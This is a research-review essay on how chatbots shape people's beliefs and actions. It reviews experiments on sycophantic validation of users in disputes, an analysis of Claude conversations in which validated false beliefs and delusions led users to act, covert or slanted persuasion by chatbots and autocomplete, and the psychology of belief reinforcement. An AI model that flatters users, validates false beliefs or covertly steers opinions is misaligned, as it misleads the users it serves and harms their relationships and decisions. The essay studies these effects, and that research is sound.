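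The researchers then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares people who got a sycophantic answer with those who got a critical one.

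| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people knew the other person and had presumably already formed a view. Willingness to act changed less than belief did in every experiment, and about half as much in the real disputes. This comparison is rough because the two questions measure different things, but a gap is plausible, since a person can feel wholly in the right and still apologise to keep a friend.

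Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from critical chatbots making people more willing to apologise. The experiments cannot show how much. The researchers did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as quiet approval. So in the partner case, a chatbot that only helps word a complaint might seem to agree with it.

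Willingness is also only an intention, and *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, warns that hypothetical intentions can be poor predictors of behaviour. The letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute are a little closer to action, although apologising in a study is much easier than apologising in person. In the letters, 75% of the people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

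In the experiment with labels, people trusted a reply less and rated it lower when the researchers said it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Whether they saw the adviser as objective seemed to matter more, since those who did were more strongly influenced. Some participants called the sycophantic chatbot "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own side of the story.

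### Acting on beliefs in real conversations

Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment that encourages people to leave their partners, so evidence about drastic actions has to come from ordinary chatbot use. The largest analysis, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

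Researchers looked for three ways a conversation with a chatbot can lead people away from the facts or from their own values. They illustrated these with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

- Reality distortion gives the user a false picture of the world. The chatbot might lead this person to think that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species.
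- Value judgment distortion replaces the user's own sense of what matters. The person knows what is in the forest, but the chatbot pressures them into putting the economy first.
- Action distortion leads the user to do something that does not fit their values. The person wants to protect the forest but lets the chatbot write their public comment, and the comment does not say what they think.

A transcript seldom shows what a user values or what happened next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured *potential* distortion, meaning the conversation could plausibly have had one of these effects. They called a distortion *actualized* when the transcript contained signs that it had happened, such as a user saying they had acted on a false belief or regretted a message they had sent.

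Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for action distortion and for value judgment distortion was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software. Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of all conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or roughly 700 and 270 conversations in the sample. The researchers found no actualized cases of value judgment distortion.

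In the cases of actualized reality distortion, users accepted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that the chatbot had validated, and some of these conversations involved delusions. Users reported filing documents, ending relationships, moving home and confronting people they thought were plotting against them. Some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most said they still held the belief, and few expressed regret. People also gave a thumbs-up to conversations like these more often than to conversations in general, which suggests that they saw nothing wrong.

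In many cases of actualized action distortion, someone had sent a partner, relative or love interest a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it almost immediately. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." These users did what the chatbot suggested without adopting its view, so they probably don't meet Guingrich and colleagues' definition of belief offloading.

The way the researchers identified cases partly produces the apparent contrast between people who act on a belief and keep it and people who act on a script and regret it. They often recognised action distortion by the user's regret, so a user who sent a drafted message and was happy with it would usually not have counted. For reality distortion, a report of acting on a false belief was enough.

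It is also unclear from these conversations whether the chatbot introduced any of the users' beliefs. Reality distortion most often occurred when the chatbot validated something the user already suspected, usually at the user's request. Someone already convinced that a colleague was spying on them might have confronted the colleague anyway. The chatbot may have made them more certain or led them to act sooner, but nobody can tell without a control group.

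The rates are uncertain too. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they missed anyone who acted but never mentioned it, or who mentioned it only in a later conversation. They therefore regard their figures for actualized cases as a probable lower bound. But false positives could matter just as much, because the cases are so rare. If the classifiers wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 4,000, those mistakes would make up about half of the reported cases of actualized reality distortion. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise. The cases show that some people do take serious steps after a chatbot validates a false belief, but the figures give only a rough idea of how many.

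### Changing minds and getting people to act

We could learn much more about behaviour from the experiments on persuasion if the conversations that changed people's opinions most were also the ones that got them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,779 people in Britain in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Chatbots spent about seven minutes trying to persuade some of them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group had a conversation about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

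The persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first of two studies and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first study, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were also 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity.

However, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

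Information also affected support and signing differently. When the researchers told chatbots to give people information about the issue, support for the petition rose almost three times as much as it did with other instructions, but people were no more likely to sign. In the second study, giving information raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of any strategy. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

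The two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only 15 and eight data points, they are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. They also compare versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so they do not show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. A separate, exploratory analysis, which is more informative about individuals, found that the effect on opinions came mainly from people who had not already supported the cause, while the effect on signing came mainly from people who had.

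A chatbot can therefore prompt a lot of action without giving anyone a new belief. Someone who opposed nuclear weapons before the conversation, and signs a petition because a chatbot asks them to, is acting on a belief they already held. In Guingrich and colleagues' terms, this person meets half of the commitment condition without any uptake.

Other research on AI and behaviour gives mixed results. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested AI-written letters about the climate, presented as if from the future, on parents in the United States. The letters moved the parents emotionally but did not consistently change their behaviour. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues extended their comparison of AI and human persuaders to charitable giving, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. One likely reason for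 the difference is that the letters could not answer objections or ask for a donation at the right moment, though the causes and the money or effort required also differed.

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, an older meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI was less effective than humans at shaping intentions, but found no significant difference for attitudes or actual behaviour. Because these results compare AI with humans, they do not show that AI changes people's intentions less than their attitudes. They also cover many kinds of AI, including virtual assistants and robot journalists. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers only language models, but it found just seven suitable studies and had to pool measures as different as agreement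 with a policy and compliance with a request. Pooling these measures hides the difference that the petition experiments found between them.

People whose opinions changed but who did not sign are harder to interpret. The second petition study raised support by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, and an opponent who becomes slightly less opposed has no reason to sign. That person may still hold a planted belief, such as a new fact about what nuclear weapons cost, and may use it in an argument with a friend months later. Guingrich and colleagues sometimes count this kind of reasoning as commitment, but a researcher who counted only signatures would record no effect.

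## Does acting on a belief strengthen it?

Guingrich and colleagues assume, but do not test, a "compounding cycle" in which acting on a belief strengthens it, which leads to more action. Psychologists have studied parts of this cycle since the 1950s, and some of the classic experiments have held up better than others.

Acting on a belief might strengthen it in two ways. The person may adjust their view to fit what they have done, without learning anything new. The action may also lead to events that seem to confirm the belief. Both could happen to a user who confronts their partner because of a belief. The user may want to think the argument was justified, and the partner may reply coldly, which could seem to confirm the belief.

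### Arguing for something you don't believe

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and that they try to reduce this discomfort. In an experiment published in 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, and then asked them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Some students received $1 for this and others $20. The students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than the others did. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for a lie, but the students with $1 could justify what they had said only by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

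Daryl Bem thought this could be explained without discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people who have no strong feelings on a subject work out what they think from what they do, much as an observer would. If a student praises a task for only $1, an observer will conclude that the student liked it, and so will the student. Bem described the experiment to other people and asked them to guess the students' attitudes. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings.

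Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay against their own view and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that the students who were reminded will change their minds more, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Many small studies found this, often with large effects. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported a *d* of 2.40 with 10 students in each group.

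Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a version of that study with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. In nearly all the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, which few students want. A third group wrote about other policies the university might consider. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 9.

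| What students wrote | How free they felt to refuse | Support for higher fees afterwards | Change since a survey about two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for higher fees, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions about other policies, with the reminder | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their attitudes (*d* = −0.03). Writing the arguments had a small effect. Students who wrote for higher fees with the reminder ended up more favourable than those who wrote about other policies (*d* = 0.26), though on average they still strongly opposed the increase. The students who wrote about other policies also became half a point more favourable after the first survey, so only about half of the one-point change in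 the groups that argued for higher fees came from writing the arguments.

It is less clear why the writing had an effect. Students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, which fits dissonance theory better than Bem's. But among the students who argued for higher fees with the reminder, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable afterwards, and the researchers found no sign that discomfort had caused the change. This is not conclusive, because firm opponents of higher fees would presumably feel worst and change least anyway. Vaidis and colleagues also consider self-persuasion, in which people are convinced by their own arguments. This seems the simplest explanation, since a student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may well find a good one.

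If self-persuasion is the main cause, the reasoning that goes into an action matters more than the action itself. A user who writes their partner a long message listing examples of disrespect could become more convinced of the disrespect even if they never send it, while a user who slams a door without a word would not.

The user also differs from these students in acting on a belief they already hold. In 1977, Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed that dissonance explains attitude change when people argue for a position they reject, and that self-perception explains it when they could already accept the position. If so, Bem's self-perception theory would be the better guide to a newly planted belief. However, their experiment relied on giving students a choice about the essay, and that part of the method failed in the replication.

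Dissonance might still matter after the user's argument with their partner. Evidence that the partner was respectful all along would be unwelcome, because it would mean the user had hurt them without good reason. We can't learn much about this from the essays on tuition fees, because the students who wrote them hadn't harmed anyone they loved.

### Telling someone else

People often act on a belief about someone by talking about them. In 1978, E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes gave students a description of a man whose behaviour could seem either confident or conceited. The students then described him in writing to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and their own memories and opinions of the man later shifted in the same direction. Students who knew the listener's attitude but never wrote a description did not show this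 shift. The effect, which Higgins and Rholes called "saying is believing", was stronger about two weeks later than on the day of the experiment.

Later experiments by Higgins, Gerald Echterhoff and others reproduced the effect, but mainly when speakers trusted the listener's judgement. People who slanted a description for some other reason, such as a reward, tended to keep their own opinion. Speakers therefore seem to treat a trusted listener's attitude as information about the person they are describing. If the user complains about their partner to a friend who has never liked the partner, the user may come away more convinced that the complaint is fair, partly because of what they said and partly because the friend seemed to agree.

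### Preferring what you chose

In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances such as toasters, let them choose one of two to keep, and had them rate everything again. Ratings of the chosen appliance tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one to fall. Psychologists call this widening gap "spreading", and for decades they took it as evidence that people come to prefer an option because they chose it.

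Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people hurriedly rate two toasters, and all give both a 6. Half of them actually like toaster A at 7 and toaster B at 5, and the other half like them the other way round. Each person chooses the toaster they prefer, then rates both again more carefully. The chosen toaster rises from 6 to 7 and the rejected one falls from 6 to 5. That makes two points of spreading, although nobody's preferences have changed, because the choices reflected preferences that the first ratings hadn't captured.

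To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice *before* choosing. The gap between the ratings still widened in favour of the item they later chose, although the choice could not have caused this. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found that the theorem behind the critique is wrong as stated, though it holds in a narrower case. The experimental result does not depend on the theorem, and researchers changed their methods to account for the problem.

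Once they did, an effect of choice remained. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with corrected designs (2,191 participants) and found an average *d* of 0.40. Johansson and colleagues (2013) came to a similar conclusion from experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers trick people into thinking they chose an option they had rejected. The options were faces, and participants later chose the rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive. A hidden preference is an unlikely explanation, because the participants had originally preferred the other face.

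For the cycle to compound, the effect would have to last until the next action. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (2012) reviews older studies with conflicting results. In one, changes in people's ratings of books held steady for half an hour, and in another, changes in their ratings of jobs had disappeared after 90 minutes. The user's belief about their partner also differs from a preference for a toaster because it can be true or false.

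Chen and Risen's critique also applies to research on chatbots. Suppose researchers plant the same belief in many users, note who acts on it, and find a week later that those who acted are more convinced. Those users may have been more convinced from the start than their first ratings showed. The same problem affects the conversations in which people told Claude that they had confronted someone and still held the belief that led them to do it. To test whether acting strengthened the belief, researchers would have to randomly assign who acts.

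### Writing with slanted autocomplete

Some researchers have come close to this by randomly assigning people writing tools. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers set GPT-3 to suggest continuations arguing that it is good for one group of writers and that it is bad for another. A control group wrote without help.

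People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted answers to a later survey, in which 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. These shifts were small (*d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one) and less than half as large as those in the writing, so people wrote quite a lot that they did not go on to endorse.

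This experiment had no group that only read the arguments, so it could not show whether writing had added anything. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) included such a group. In the first of its two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and some wrote with neither. The assistant moved attitudes towards its side by almost half a point on a five-point scale and had a stronger effect than the list.

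The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. Their attitudes again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Some participants received a warning about the slant before writing and others learned about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

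Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting slanted views into their own writing. That is plausible, but reading a list differs from using autocomplete in other ways too. A list appears once, before people start to write, whereas autocomplete offers an argument each time they pause to think of one and fits it to the sentence they are writing. People may pay more attention to autocomplete's suggestions for that reason.

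In the first experiment of *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), about 30% of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their attitudes also shifted. If accepting a suggestion is what strengthens a belief, their attitudes should not have changed. But these participants chose not to accept suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group before they wrote anything. This makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable than the main result.

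Writers who reject an assistant's suggestion may still end up writing about it. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people about replays of their own writing sessions and analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media. One person had meant to write mostly about its benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a reply to it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. They felt in control because they could refuse or edit anything, although they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

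The session data fit these accounts. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering that topic in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in words they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had begun to write, so someone who started writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. But people randomly assigned a favourable assistant also wrote about different topics from those assigned a critical one.

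Someone who accepts no suggestions may therefore still write a slanted essay in their own words, and writing it could persuade them, as it persuaded the students who argued for higher fees. Reading the suggestions could also be enough to change their mind. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and named three candidates: dissonance, self-perception and "biased scanning", in which slanted ideas come to mind more easily.

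These experiments also can't separate adopting a belief from strengthening it by acting on it, because people read a claim, wrote about it and formed a view of it within a few minutes. The results are good evidence that writing with a slanted tool can give people a new belief, but weaker evidence that acting on that belief strengthens it. A direct test would give everyone the same conversation with a chatbot, then ask a randomly chosen half to act on what it said, for example by writing to a friend about it. The others could each read one of those letters, so that both groups saw the same arguments.

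It is a little surprising that the warnings failed, because in an experiment described earlier, people who knew that a chatbot intended to persuade them were harder to persuade. One possible reason is that people who distrust a chatbot can discount its arguments, but can't so easily discount an argument they think is their own. The warnings were also general. Someone who is told that suggestions lean one way still doesn't know which of their own reasons is bad. The corrections that worked so well in the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, dealt with false claims one at a time.

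### Evidence that the believer has produced

In the experiments so far, people changed their view of something that stayed the same, but a person can react to how they are treated. In 1977, Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid paired 51 male students with 51 female students for phone calls. Each man saw a photograph of an attractive or an unattractive woman and thought it showed his partner. The researchers had assigned the photographs at random, and the women didn't know about them. Judges who heard only the women's side of the calls rated the women whose partners thought them attractive as friendlier and more sociable. The men had treated these women more warmly, and the women had been warmer in return.

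Psychologists call this behavioural confirmation. They have since found it in other settings, but it is usually weaker outside the laboratory. In 2005, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed decades of research on teachers' expectations and concluded that they do affect pupils, but usually only slightly. Expectations predict pupils' results mainly because teachers often judge their pupils accurately.

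A 1998 study by Geraldine Downey and colleagues is closer to the partner case. The researchers filmed couples discussing a subject they disagreed about. Women who anxiously expected rejection behaved more negatively during these discussions, and their partners were angrier afterwards. The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so some of the women may have expected rejection because their partners had often been angry before.

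A small calculation shows what this could do to a belief. Suppose the chatbot has raised the user's belief that their partner does not respect them to 0.6. The user confronts the partner, who replies coldly. The user thinks that a disrespectful partner would reply coldly with probability 0.8 and a respectful one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' theorem, the belief should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86.

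But 0.2 may be the right figure only for a calm conversation. Many respectful people turn cold when someone accuses them of disrespect. If confrontation makes a cold reply 0.7 likely even from a respectful partner, the belief should rise only to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The reply is the same in both calculations. It is weak evidence in the second because the user would probably have got it either way. The confrontation also weakens the evidence from a warm reply:

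| Partner's reply | User's belief if they ignore the effect of the confrontation | User's belief if they allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Warm | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A user who ignores the confrontation reads too much into either reply, but the errors don't cancel out, because confrontation makes cold replies much more common. If the user's initial belief of 0.6 was reasonable, the probability of a cold reply is 0.76. Averaged over both replies, a user who allows for the confrontation stays at 0.6, while one who ignores it ends at 0.72. For the second user, the confrontation has strengthened the belief on average without providing evidence that justifies the increase.

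The danger is greatest when the belief is false. A respectful partner would reply coldly to a calm question 20% of the time and to a confrontation 70% of the time. After three confrontations that each got a cold reply, a user who ignored the effect of confronting their partner would be about 99% sure of the disrespect, compared with 69% for a user who allowed for it. These figures treat the replies as separate pieces of evidence, which overstates their weight, because a partner who is still upset about the first argument is likely to be cold in the second. The user may also ask the chatbot what the cold reply means, and it will have only the user's account of the confrontation.

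There is some evidence that people do make this mistake. In 1986, Daniel Gilbert and Edward Jones had participants tell another person whether to read aloud a prepared liberal answer or a prepared conservative one. Although the participants had chosen the answers themselves, they still judged the other person's politics partly by those answers. The cause of a partner's coldness is less obvious, so it should be easier to overlook.

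Confrontation can also make a false belief true. A partner who hears the same accusation every week may lose respect for the person making it. The user's belief would then be true, but the user would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot had been right about the partner at the start. A researcher who checked only whether the belief was true at the end would miss that the confrontations had made it true.

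### When acting corrects a belief

Acting on a false belief can also be the quickest way to lose it. Suppose a chatbot trained on false documents tells someone to bake cakes at 450°F. The person is 90% sure the advice is right, and thinks a cake has a 10% chance of burning if it is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong. One burnt cake lowers their confidence in the advice to 50%, and a second lowers it to 10%.

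Burning the cake corrects the baker's belief because it happens within the hour, nobody can mistake a burnt cake for a good one, and the baker's expectations don't affect the oven. The baker could still keep the belief by deciding that their oven runs hot, but they can easily check that with a thermometer. A partner's reply comes just as quickly, but it is harder to interpret and depends on how the user spoke.

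Some actions keep people away from evidence that would correct their beliefs. The newcomer to Cambridge who always shops at Waitrose never sees ALDI's prices. Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook studied this kind of situation in 2004 with a computer game in which players chose which beans to eat. Some beans gave them energy and others took it away, and players learned about a bean only by eating it. Players who wrongly thought a bean was good soon discovered their mistake, but those who wrongly thought it was bad avoided it and kept their belief. A user who withdraws from their partner may be in the same position, since they give the partner fewer chances to show respect.

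Dissonance theory suggests that even clear feedback can fail to correct a belief when people have given up a lot for it. The best-known example is in *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954. Some members had left their jobs. The book reports that when no flood came, the most committed members became more convinced and began to look for converts. In 2025, Thomas Kelly disputed this account using newly opened archives. He found that the group's leader recanted and that the group stopped seeking converts and broke up. If Kelly is right, the group eventually accepted the feedback. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, also considers new archival work on the case.

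The user could get better evidence by describing what happened and asking the partner about it without accusing them. If the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 hold for a calm conversation, a cold reply would justify a belief of 0.86, and a warm one should lower it to 0.27. Even then, one conversation would be less conclusive than one cake, because people can disagree about what counts as respect.

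## What happens to beliefs over days and weeks of use?

In most experiments on chatbots and belief, each person has a single conversation. But regular users come back for months, sometimes with the same question. A user who suspects their partner of disrespect, for example, may ask the chatbot about it after every argument.

Small shifts in belief might add up over repeated conversations. Users might get used to the chatbot or start to resist it, so that each conversation changes their beliefs less than the one before. They might also come to trust it and check its later claims less carefully.

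Whether shifts add up depends partly on how quickly they fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of a political conversation remained after a month. If the effect fades by the same proportion every week, about 80% of it survives each week. Suppose a user has one conversation a week on the same subject, and each one moves their belief by 3 points. Just after the eighth conversation, the total shift is

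3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁷) ≈ 12.5 points.

The total would never exceed 15 points, however long the user continued, because at that level fading would remove 3 points a week, as much as continued use would add. Habituation or resistance would lower the total, and growing trust would raise it.

### Hearing the same claim again

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, even if they have been given no evidence for it. Psychologists first demonstrated this illusory truth effect in 1977, and it occurs with both true and false statements. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Ease is often a reasonable guide, because in everyday life statements that are easy to process tend to be true.

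The illusory truth effect is real but fairly small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it estimated an effect size of 0.37 (Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same as Cohen's *d*). Results varied a lot between studies, partly because people did different tasks when they first saw a statement.

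The more often people see a statement, the truer it seems to them. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The second encounter raised perceived truth the most, and each further one added less. This illusory truth effect also weakens with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. They found the effect at every delay, but it was smaller at the longer ones.

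Judging a claim's truth at first sight seems to prevent the effect. According to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), earlier experiments found that people who rated a statement's truth when they first saw it did not rate it higher later. A user who stops to ask whether a chatbot's claim is true may therefore be less affected.

A user who keeps returning to a subject will probably meet the same claims again, so chatbots could well produce the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim more believable. But a chatbot usually rewords what it repeats, while the classic experiments show people the same sentence twice. Research connecting the effect with language models has mainly studied the models rather than their users. *Susceptibility to Influence* compared GPT-3 with people, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) looked for the effect in simulated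 social media users run by language models. Neither tested whether people believe a claim more because a chatbot keeps making it.

### Do small shifts add up?

The most direct test of whether persuasion accumulates is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first used a chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version that looked for chances to argue against their views on universal basic income, while the rest used an unmodified one. Participants answered a question about basic income in weekly surveys and three questions in a final survey, without the chatbot's help. About 81% of each group completed the final survey.

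By then, the persuasive version had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the seven weekly surveys, and the gap did not appear to grow.

One reason is that many users never saw the arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had seen it mentioned, so the researchers gave all users an economic news story and suggested topics about money, but 40% still never saw a mention.

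The persuasive version increased the share of people who came across the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided the overall shift by 0.51 to estimate the effect on the people the arguments reached. The estimated effect was still small.

| Who the estimate covers | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone who had the persuasive version for eight weeks | 0.034 |
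| People who met the argument because they had that version | 0.068 |
| People whose conversations gave it an opening in the last day before the final survey | 0.099 |
| People who had one openly persuasive conversation instead | 0.36 |

The larger shift among people with a recent opening suggests that the chatbot's remarks had an effect that soon faded. When the researchers counted openings from the whole last week, the shift was only 0.059. These figures are less reliable than the others because people chose what to talk about, and those who discussed money that week may have differed from those who did not.

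People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations over eight weeks, compared with 0.78 for those whose conversations had offered the fewest. The first group was no more persuaded than the second. But both averages are low, so the comparison provides little evidence about someone who hears the same argument every week.

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. Each person kept the same subject and the same model, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral, and sent the model ten messages each week. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they still held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

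*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's convictions stayed largely stable. Those who were highly convinced after the first conversation rarely became much less convinced, and ratings typically moved by about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Yet many also reported a fairly large change of opinion.

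These answers are compatible, because someone can learn something new about climate policy and still stand by what they first wrote, and someone who became more certain may have counted that as a change. Carrillo and colleagues treat the reported change more as a sign that people felt influenced than as a measure of lasting change in belief.

The stable convictions are weak evidence that the chatbots had no effect. Participants rated their conviction only after each conversation, so the ratings would miss any shift that happened during the first one. The study had no control group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much convictions would have changed without one. The website also encouraged people to challenge the model by offering ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" The model had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the user's arguments, but not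 to win the user over to a particular side.

Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 of them after quality checks. People who disliked arguing with a chatbot were probably more likely to drop out, and they may have responded differently from those who stayed.

### Beliefs that changed without an argument

One belief did change over weeks of use, although no chatbot was told to argue for it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and talked as if they had experiences of their own. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, about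 either personal matters or politics, and 89% finished.

At the end, people who had talked to the warmer versions scored about 5 points higher, out of 100, on questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. For them, the warmer versions made a difference of 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

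Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they extend an impression of one chatbot to AI in general. That may be right, but timing could also explain the result. The people who talked every weekday answered soon after their last conversation, whereas the single conversation may have changed beliefs at first and the change may have faded during the month.

Flattery, by contrast, did not make people steadily surer of themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some discussed 12 personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and others had no chatbot. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone, so that agreement could do harm.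 About 84% of people with a chatbot completed every conversation, and 90% of those without one completed both surveys.

People's certainty in their own view stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version were more certain than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. They were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong.

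In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism instead, so much of the gap they found may have come from the criticism.

The three weeks of flattery did make people slightly less satisfied with their social interactions. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although they spent as much time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this seemed to explain part of the difference. A chatbot might therefore lower someone's opinion of their partner without criticising the partner, just by being easier to talk to.

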